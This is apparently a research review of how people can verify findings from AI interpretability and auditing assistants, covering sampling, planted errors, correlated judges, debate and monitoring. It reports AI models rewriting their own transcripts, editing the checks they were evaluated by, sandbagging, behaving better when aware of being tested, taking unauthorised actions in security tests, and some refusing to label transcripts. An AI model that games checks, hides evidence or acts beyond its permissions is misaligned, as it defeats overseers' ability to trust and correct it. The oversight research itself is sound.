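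METR also wants developers to protect the records that investigators depend on. In a post on 6 October, it argued that companies should treat observability tools, the software that records what agents do, as critical to security because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. As the altered transcripts show, even a careful person who reads every line may get a false account if an agent can change its own record without leaving a trace.

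Better access also gives investigators more to read. During the OpenAI investigation, the number of transcripts grew from about 80 to about 1,300. This made the findings more complete but also made the team more dependent on its analysis agents. Evaluators with employee-like access will have the same problem unless they have much more time or better ways to check what their agents report. They could at least mark which claims a person has verified, as Wijk and colleagues did for some of their anecdotes.

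## How a person can check an agent's findings

In the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood's team tested the claims that needed little time, money or skill to check and took many of the others on trust. The bottled-water claim about heat is easy to check and the claim about feature 4012 is much harder, so the developer will probably check only the first, even if the second is more likely to be wrong.

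Several kinds of check can reduce the time a person spends checking or help them use it better. Nobody seems to have tested these checks with people who use a white-box interpretability assistant. Most of the evidence comes from agents that check other agents' work and from people using other AI tools.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when it takes less time than it saves on average. Bai and colleagues found that experts spent an average of 2.2 hours checking one piece of interpretability research, including rerunning its code. If a check catches 60% of errors and a wrong explanation wastes 40 hours of retraining, a 2.2-hour check saves time on average when more than about 9% of explanations are wrong. A developer who might release a dangerous model has more at stake than retraining time, and should check even when errors are much rarer.

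People seem to make this trade-off informally. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants gave up some of their pay to get an AI's help when the task was harder or the AI's explanations were easier to follow. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They listed 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they didn't, and in the remaining three they did, but they also did so without the explanation. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks. They limit their argument to decisions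 about single cases and exclude model auditing, but it still applies when the developer is deciding whether to accept one particular claim.

An assistant can make its findings easier to check by attaching evidence that others can rerun. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author organises an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Many research agents leave readers with that work. Of the 24 systems in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with a run that somebody else could repeat. According to the survey, reconstructing a run requires at least the random seed and a record of the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a screenshot or a selected transcript isn't enough.

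### Three questions about a finding

A person checking a finding needs to know whether the agent ran the experiment as reported, whether the result supports the claim, and whether the agent missed a better hypothesis.

*RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting integrity problems in the work of research agents, has a checklist with separate items for numbers and causal explanations. One item is whether the numbers match the records and whether each number is the quantity its label describes. Another is whether each causal explanation is based on an experiment that isolates the cause. The checklist also covers words such as "all" or "verified" that the records don't justify, and unfavourable results left out of the summary.

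The bottled-water report could pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the chatbot really recommends bottled water whenever a question suggests that the user will be thirsty. Hot weather is one such case, and salty food is another. The assistant's 200 answers are real, and removing the word "hot" did lower the rate from 60% to 12%. But how far a result favours heat over thirst depends on the ratio

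P(result if heat is the cause) / P(result if thirst is the cause),

and both hypotheses predict the drop, so the ratio is close to 1. The experiment says almost nothing about which is right.

Missed hypotheses are the hardest problem to check for, because the evidence that would reveal them isn't in the report. A reader can compare the report's numbers with a log, but the log only contains questions the assistant asked. If it never asked about salty food, the reader would have to think of the thirst hypothesis independently to notice the omission.

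### Rerunning the key experiment

Repeating the most important experiment shows whether the assistant reported it accurately. Bai and colleagues automated this for interpretability research with MechEvalAgent, which works in Scribe's notebooks. A fresh copy of the model receives the plan and the code and tries to reproduce the results. It can't see the original report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

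Human experts used the same checklist on the 30 pieces of research and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the experts had missed. In one case, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but disabling it had only 73% of the effect of disabling random components. The experts had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the failures that experts found. One report gave a neuron's contribution to a whole task as +0.13, but the number came from a single translation test. Bai and colleagues think people are better at judging interpretation and scope, while agents are better at the tedious work of running code. MechEvalAgent usually finished checking agents' work in under 30 minutes.

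MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code. When the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement averaged about 45%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them checked each piece. MechEvalAgent also recorded a failure if any of its three runs reported one, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. A developer using such a tool should keep a copy of the original files that the tool can't change.

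### Predictions on new inputs

The developer can ask the assistant to predict the results of new prompts before anyone runs them. For example, given 20 pairs of new questions, it could predict which question in each pair will produce more recommendations. An assistant that guessed at random would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts.

The choice of questions matters more than the number. If every pair contrasts a hot day with a cold one, the assistant will do well even if the real cause is thirst rather than heat. A pair that contrasts a winter walk after a salty breakfast with a short errand on a hot day would separate the two hypotheses. Predictions can expose a missed hypothesis if someone includes inputs for which the hypotheses predict different answers.

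This kind of test has exposed explanations that looked good on earlier data. Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions that had all scored at least 0.8, but the neurons were active for only 64% of new text that fitted the descriptions. In a similar test, MechEvalAgent gets up to three attempts to find a new model or dataset and check whether a finding holds there. Its tests were sometimes shallow. It might check only that another model's early layers did roughly the same job, which the experts didn't accept as evidence that the finding generalised.

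### Scrambled data and planted errors

A developer can also give the assistant false results to see whether its conclusion depends on the data. They could shuffle the chatbot's answers among the questions and ask a fresh copy of the assistant to explain the pattern. If it still blames heat, its explanation didn't come from the answers. It may have guessed from the questions, for example. The noise test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used the same principle. An assistant that passes has used the data, but it may still have misread them.

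A related check is to have the assistant investigate a clean model, meaning one with nothing to find. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang rewarded an auditing agent for finding hidden behaviour. With two simpler forms of reward, the agent learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include clean models in the training to keep false alarms low. If an assistant has never investigated a clean model, its false-alarm rate is unknown, though its developer can measure it fairly easily.

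Planting errors in a set of findings tests how well a checker, whether a person or another agent, can catch them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI models could find in papers that evaluate government policies. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July the model Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of errors in papers that had one each. The cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

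These scores may not apply to other kinds of work. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the same underlying model, did the first search for deception in the OpenAI investigation and missed every altered transcript. Nobody had tested the search on planted examples of that kind of alteration.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a developer hides 20 errors in a long report, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones. The reviewer seems to catch about 75% of errors, so the report probably contained about 8 real errors, of which about 2 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often too optimistic.

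### A second agent

A second agent can repeat an investigation without taking much of anyone's time, but it needs the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged a bad answer only after researchers also showed it three passages of evidence. The second agent should therefore get the target model and the raw results, but not the first agent's report, which might lead it to the same conclusion.

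Two agents can still make the same mistake independently of any report. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with AI judges that chose the better of two answers. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Using models from different companies didn't help much.

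To see what this means for a yes-or-no finding, suppose each of two agents is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is 0.1. If their errors are independent, this is 1%, and when the agents agree there is about a 1% chance that they are both wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both are wrong is 6%, and agreement leaves about a 7% chance of error. The second agent has then reduced the risk only from 10% to 7%.

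The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. It also found that they tend to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company or model family.

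Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by adding small open models to the strong ones, because weaker models make different mistakes. This doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But weaker models also make more mistakes, and the three strongest models still had the most accurate majority vote on that test, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixture.

Bai and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many failures both the experts and MechEvalAgent missed. The experts found 87 failures and MechEvalAgent found 118, including 67 that the experts also found. If the two found failures independently, the total would be about 87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153. Together they found 138, which leaves about 15 that both missed. Shared blind spots would make the true number higher, and any false alarms among MechEvalAgent's findings would make it lower.

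### Committing to a view first

Before reading the report, the developer can write down what they think causes the recommendations and what evidence would change their mind. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in these three groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who were given the suggestion and an explanation without any of these steps.

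Forcing reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't remove it. On those questions, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with an ordinary explanation, 27% with forcing and 49% without any AI. Over all the questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short delay. When people liked and trusted the system more, they tended to do worse on questions where its suggestion was wrong.

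A later experiment more directly tested the effect of answering before seeing an AI's advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers 12 classroom problems, half of them with misleading AI advice. Each answer had to include a plan and a reason.

| | Answered before seeing the advice | Saw the advice first |
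|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The small difference when the advice was right wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real disadvantage. A panel of experts decided which answers were correct, and Yan chose misleading advice that would seem plausible.

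Other tests found no benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed cases with an AI. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so it made few errors for an independent first opinion to catch. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

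Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but its list of diagnoses still fully matched the doctor's in 48% of cases when it could see that answer, compared with 3% when it couldn't. A developer who writes down a guess, such as "advertising in the training data", should therefore keep it from the assistant until the investigation is over. Otherwise the assistant may just find evidence for the developer's guess and report it back.

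A person can form a first opinion about a model's behaviour more easily than about an internal feature such as feature 4012. Someone who knows little about the model's internals can at least list other possible causes of the recommendations and check which ones the assistant tested.

### Checking a random sample

When a report makes hundreds of claims, a person can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the developer checks 60 claims and finds no errors. Setting

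(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 4.9%. If the error rate were higher than that, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%. To get the limit below 1%, the developer would need 299 claims without an error.

If each check took 2.2 hours, 60 checks would take 132 hours, or more than three working weeks. Checking only the easy claims would save time, but their error rate may differ from that of the whole report. Suppose a report has 500 claims about behaviour, which are easy to check and of which 1% are wrong, and 100 about the model's internals, of which 30% are wrong. A developer who checks 60 claims about behaviour has about an even chance of finding no errors. They might then conclude that fewer than 5% of all the claims are wrong, when the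 true figure is 5.8%, and they would miss the much higher error rate among claims about internals. A random sample of 60 claims from the whole report would contain no errors only about 2% of the time.

The calculation also holds only if the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker catches only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes about 4.9% / *d*, or about 8% when *d* is 60%. If the checker shares a misunderstanding with the assistant, *d* is zero for the resulting errors, and more checks won't reveal them. Checking 60 claims with another copy of the same model may therefore reveal little about the mistakes that matter most.

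An assistant that can guess which claims a person will check could cut corners on the others. Using an economic model, Gans and Holden (2026) conclude in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that even rare audits can deter misconduct if the agent can't learn in advance what will be audited and can't destroy the evidence. The developer should wait until the assistant has finished its report before drawing the sample of claims to check, and should keep the raw results where the assistant can't edit them.

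Checking a valid sample of the report's claims helps estimate how accurate the report is overall, but it can't establish whether a claim outside the sample is true. If the decision to release the chatbot depends on a single claim, the developer should check that claim even if it isn't in the sample.

### When problems are rare

Sampling is a poor way to find a few serious problems in a large collection of transcripts, so investigators may use an AI auditor to decide which ones people should read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a pilot test of such auditors on transcripts of AI agents at work. METR had collected the transcripts, and human reviewers had labelled them for misbehaviour. In one, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that measured its performance so that every solution would pass.

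The pilot allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, so an auditor wrongly flagged one in 20 harmless transcripts. At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson had kept the prompt close to METR's original and suspect a different prompt would have worked.

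The 80% figure may be too high for a model that is good at hiding. In most of the sandbagging examples, researchers had told the model to sabotage a task and edited mentions of the instruction out of its written reasoning. The human team in the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues had much less success with models trained to underperform.

Even if an auditor detects 80% of misbehaviour, most of its alarms will be false if misbehaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, the auditor catches 80 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless transcripts, it raises 495 false alarms.

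| Share of transcripts that are bad | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The auditor still saves a lot of reading. If 1% of the transcripts are bad, a person would read 575 flagged transcripts to find 80 bad ones, compared with about 8,000 if they read at random. But the auditor would miss another 20 bad transcripts, and nobody would read those.

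A second auditor could screen the 575 alarms. If its false alarms were independent of the first auditor's, about 25 of the 495 false alarms would remain. If the two auditors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.56, like the errors of the strong judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, about 288 would remain.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second use also becomes harder when misbehaviour is rare. An investigator can estimate the share of bad transcripts as

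(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct. If the false-alarm rate were 5.5% but the investigator assumed it was 5%, they would estimate 1% for a collection in which only about 0.3% of transcripts were bad. The investigator would need to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely on transcripts like the ones under review.

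A person can start by reading the transcripts that the auditor scored as most concerning. By doing this, Anthropic's researcher caught the two saboteurs that the agent's report had missed.

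## Whether such assistants help people oversee more capable models

A developer who doubts the bottled-water report can repeat its main experiment in an afternoon. Checking gets harder as target models become more capable, because fewer people can follow their work or think of what they might be hiding. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check unaided. The argument that interpretability assistants can help with this has five premises:

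1. Human time is the bottleneck in oversight.
2. Agents find things that people would miss.
3. A finding is easier to check than to make.
4. The assistant's errors aren't aimed at the person who reads its report.
5. People adjust how far they rely on the assistant to the quality of its evidence.

No experiment has tested the whole argument. The evidence for the first two premises comes mostly from AI companies' accounts of their own work and from agents working alone. The evidence for the third and fifth comes from people who used AI help on other tasks.

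### Human time

AI companies have a growing number of incidents to explain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put significant effort into investigating such incidents. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act.

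Agents are much cheaper than people for some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each of their agents cost about $4. The agents looked for ways to train ten known faults, such as flattery and deception, out of small models. People proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The setup favoured the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

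Cheap investigation doesn't save people time if they have to check every result. Experts in Bai and colleagues' study spent 2.2 hours on each piece of research. At that rate, one person would need 330 hours, or about eight working weeks, to check 150 methods. Each check would cost $330 at the human rate, enough to pay for 82 hours of an agent's work. As agents get cheaper, checking makes up more of the total cost.

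Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work by scoring every method with a fixed set of tests, so a person had to look closely only at the methods that scored best. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing any results, and the software stored the description so the agent couldn't change it afterwards. A separate model compared the description with the code and rejected any method where the two didn't match.

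An interpretability assistant rarely has a score that shows which of its explanations is right. If it produces 150 explanations of a model's bottled-water recommendations, no benchmark can identify the correct one. The closest substitute is to test each explanation's predictions on new questions, but someone has to choose questions on which the explanations disagree. Human time seems to be scarce, and an assistant saves it only if people can check its findings faster than they could produce them themselves.

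### Finding what people would miss

People supervise language models largely by reading their output, including the reasoning they write before an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why reading this reasoning works best on hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before each token, so it has to use the text it writes to carry out a long chain of reasoning. Planning a sophisticated cyberattack would probably require such a chain, which a person could then read.

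Monitoring a model's written reasoning offers less protection as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

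*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case in which white-box methods exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken its awareness of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

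Researchers later used the natural language autoencoder in a similar way to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the findings with other methods. The tool outputs ordinary text, so an agent can search far more of it than a person could read. But researchers used white-box tools in these cases, so we can't tell how much an agent would have found without them.

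Needing white-box tools doesn't necessarily mean needing agents to use them. On *AuditBench*, the agents did best with black-box tools, and they still missed many of the hidden behaviours. Written reasoning may also remain useful for longer than Lindsey's examples suggest. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that reasoning that leaves things out might still contain enough information for a developer to monitor a model in practice. However, those experiments are from August 2025 and used older models than the ones that worry Lindsey.

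The premise can hold even if agents are no better at investigating than people, as long as they find some things that people miss. If a person would find 50% of hidden behaviours and an agent 42%, together they could find between 50% and 92%, depending on how much their findings overlap. If their successes were independent, they would find 71%. In Bai and colleagues' study, the automated checker found 51 failures that experts had missed, so the overlap was far from complete for that kind of work. Nobody has measured this overlap for hidden behaviours in a model.

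### Models trained for oversight

The agents in these studies mostly run on general-purpose models. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, wants to train models specifically for this work. Its reasoning, given by Schwettmann (2025) in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, is that AI capabilities are growing quickly, and overseers could keep pace if they also trained on very large amounts of relevant data.

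Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out a plan for such an assistant. It would turn a person's question into a program that runs an experiment on the target, propose inputs for the program, and hand everything over for the person to run. For example, someone might ask in which situations a model deliberately underperforms. The program would give the target a set of tasks twice, once with a label that marks them as a safety evaluation. Another model would rate the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program would calculate

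gap = average rating without the label − average rating with the label.

The assistant's job would be to name a kind of task for which the gap is larger than 1.5.

To learn this, the assistant would train on the results of about 100,000 programs, each run on about 10,000 inputs. A language model would write many of the programs from descriptions of experiments in research papers. Even if the model misread a paper, the training data would be correct, because each result is what the program produced when run on the target. The assistant would learn to predict some of a program's results from the others. In the example above, it would see that the gap was larger than 1.5 and have to work out what kind of task had caused it.

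Transluce has published a plan with targets. It first wants to see progress on a few individual tasks, using about 10,000 examples, and then signs that training on 100 kinds of task helps with each one. It hopes a model with about 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) will handle new tasks without special training after about a million examples. The plan reports no results for the complete assistant.

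Transluce's *Research* page lists 2026 reports on several parts of this work: predicting how further training will change a model, finding prompts that produce an exact piece of text, and scaling "activation oracles" to models with a trillion parameters. An activation oracle, like the reader in Barez's research agenda, is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These reports cover models working alone, so they don't test whether an oversight assistant helps the person using it.

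### Checking a finding with help

Transluce's tool Docent compares large numbers of agent transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (Transluce, 2026) reports that the tool found a probable cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. This finding is easy to check, because anyone with the transcripts can count the timeouts. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 percentage points ahead. That figure is weaker evidence because it leaves out the slow tasks, where the two models may differ most.

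Programs like the ones in Steinhardt's plan would make more findings checkable in this way. But a program can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question. In the example above, a safety label might make the target more cautious, and the rater might mistake caution for a lack of skill. The gap would be real, but the target wouldn't be hiding any ability. Someone would have to notice this from the code and the answers. The plan's goal is for people to rate the assistant's programs and explanations as accurate on most questions, which would still allow many programs that answer the wrong question.

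Researchers have tried using AI to help people judge findings that they can't check by rerunning an experiment. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The method relies on flaws being easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed them out.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges didn't become more accurate in the first experiments with short debates, in 2022. In 2023, with human debaters, and in 2024, with language models, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting judges answer alone.

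Carro and colleagues then tested debate on subjects most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions.

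| Help | Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a related question | People | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Single adviser | People | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | People | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Debate | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Debate | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |

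The improvement in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below 50%, and guessing at random would have raised their score by almost nine points. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, and with that many, the final score is consistent with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%. GPT-5.2 was correct about 85% of the time before it saw any debate, so a person who copied its answers would have done much better than the people who judged debates.

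Copying an adviser's answer makes sense only if the adviser is trying to be right, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that debate's earlier successes came from comparisons with advisers who argued for the correct answer only half the time. In its own two studies, none of the kinds of help tested had an overall advantage over simply asking a modern model. The paper also reports that no published experiment known as of July 2025 had shown human judges doing better with such a method than by consulting a strong model that was free to give its honest answer. Carro and colleagues' result doesn't change this, because their adviser had to argue for whichever side it was given.

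These methods also tend to work less well as the supervised model gets stronger, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones. At a given difference in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger. Research from 2022 found that larger models are better critics, but their own work is also harder to criticise. A more capable assistant may therefore only offset the greater difficulty of checking a more capable target.

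A version of debate might suit model investigations because the two sides could run experiments. One assistant could argue that heat triggers the bottled-water recommendations, and another could argue that thirst does. The second would have a reason to test salty food, which the original assistant never tried, and the developer could rerun the deciding test. All the experiments with people described above used questions about facts, so nobody knows whether people would judge a debate about activations better than they judge an ordinary report.

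### Assistants that resemble their targets

An assistant can consistently err in the target's favour without intending to mislead anyone, for example because the two share a blind spot. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. An assistant that would also have recommended bottled water to a hiker may not notice anything odd when the target does. The problem was more serious for METR and Redwood's analysts, who used a model that was also one of the attackers.

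Some resemblance between the assistant and its target is useful. A natural language autoencoder starts as copies of the target, so it begins with the same way of representing information. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. A copy may read the target's activations well but still be bad at noticing what is wrong with them.

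A shared blind spot limits what repeated investigations can achieve. Let *s* be the share of serious behaviours that the assistant can't recognise as a problem, and *d* the chance that one run finds any of the others. If runs are otherwise independent, *n* runs find

(1 − *s*)(1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)

of all the behaviours. With *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.42, one run finds 29% and ten runs find 70%, but no number of runs can find more than 70%. The developer in the earlier example needed a detection rate of about 91% to bring a 10% suspicion down to 1%, which is impossible if the assistant is blind to more than 9% of hidden behaviours.

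Training can also leave errors that the checker is unable to notice. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes a method that trains an explainer on candidate descriptions that a language model has scored highly. This removes only the errors that the scorer notices. Carro and colleagues note the same weakness in debate. In a 2026 experiment, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

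A commenter on the Transluce essay argues that if developers train a target model on its overseer's verdicts, the target will learn to deceive the overseer. Using the overseer only for audits gives the target less to learn from, but the commenter worries that an overseer is less valuable if developers can't use it in training. A developer could use one assistant for training and keep another, which the target has never trained against, for the final audit. This would help much only if the two assistants had different blind spots.

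An assistant might also misreport its findings on purpose, and a person who sees only the report would have little chance of noticing.

A weaker assistant that people have good reason to trust would be less likely to misreport deliberately, but it would probably also find less. Transluce is partly betting that it can avoid this trade-off, since an assistant of 30 to 100 billion parameters trained on a vast number of experiments might have learned more about one large target than a bigger general-purpose model has. Developers would still have to find a trustworthy model to start from. One candidate is an earlier version of the target. According to MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), however, Fornasiere and colleagues object that many behaviours appear gradually, some during the first stage of training, so there may be no earlier version without the behaviour. They therefore trained their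 activation oracles on models that already had the behaviour under investigation.

Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models' mistakes were closely correlated even when the models came from different companies, so using assistants from several companies may not prevent shared errors. A different company's model may still help guard against an assistant's loyalty to a particular developer or its products, since two companies are unlikely to have trained in the same loyalty. It offers less protection against mistakes that come from training data, because nearly all these models train on similar text.

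People are best protected when they can reproduce the assistant's evidence with software it doesn't control, because they then don't have to rely on its honesty. This protects them much better against false claims than against omissions, whether the assistant left something out deliberately or didn't notice it.

### Following the evidence

The experiments with physicians, students and data scientists showed that people often fail to adjust their reliance to the evidence. Research on debate suggests that the form of the help matters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either an AI debate or a session with one AI adviser. Debate led to more accurate judgements and made people less likely to abandon a correct belief. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0%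 with the single adviser and by 9.9% with debate.

An interpretability assistant that gives a developer one report is closer to the single adviser. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers told the advisers in these experiments which side to argue, whereas an assistant normally tries to find the right answer. But a developer who reads one confident report also has nobody to point out its weaknesses, so even an assistant's honest mistakes could make the developer more confident in a false explanation.

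Several reviewers may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers after a debate in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest they measured for people. Judges who were very confident after a debate were also right more often. None of the methods they tried for combining AI judges' answers significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. In panels of similar judges, discussion led minorities that started with the right answer to abandon it more often than it led minorities with the wrong answer to correct it. Three developers deciding on a release should therefore write down their separate verdicts on the assistant's report before they discuss it.

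### Three jobs for an assistant

Developers can use an assistant to find leads, to produce evidence for a decision, or to certify a model as safe. The premises must meet different requirements for each use.

| Premise | Pointing to leads | Producing evidence | Certifying a model as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time is the bottleneck | Following a false lead must be cheap | Checking must take less time than investigating | People can't repeat the whole search |
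| Agents find what people miss | An occasional new finding is enough | The assistant must find the main evidence on both sides | The assistant must miss almost nothing serious |
| Findings are easy to check | A quick test settles most leads | Key experiments must be rerunnable | No quick test shows that nothing remains |
| Errors aren't aimed at the person | Matters little if people also search for themselves | Omissions can mislead | One shared blind spot can defeat the audit |
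| People follow the evidence | The test decides | The person must change their mind when a check fails | The person has little to go on except the assistant's record |

Pointing to leads demands the least of an assistant. If it suggests 20 possible problems and each takes 15 minutes to test, the developer spends five hours, which is worthwhile even if only one problem is real, provided it is serious. The main danger is that the developer reads only what the assistant points to, as METR and Redwood's investigators mostly had to. Developers can reduce this risk by setting aside some time to test their own ideas and read random transcripts.

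Evidence for a decision has to meet a higher standard, because someone will act on it. If the developer is deciding whether to retrain the bottled-water chatbot, the claim about heat can support the decision once they have rerun the test and tried the thirst hypothesis. The claim about feature 4012 shouldn't count as much until someone with the right tools has checked it. An assistant can therefore provide this kind of evidence for some claims in a report but not for others.

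The second premise is that the assistant sometimes finds what people miss, but certification requires it to hardly ever miss anything. No assistant has come close to that on tests of hidden behaviour. Certification also loses most of the benefit of easy checking. A person can confirm that a particular prompt makes a model misbehave by running it, but to confirm that no prompt does, they would have to rule out every prompt the assistant didn't try. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests would have been a poor basis for a certificate, since the 8% rate of misbehaviour appeared only after researchers had interfered with the model's awareness of being tested.

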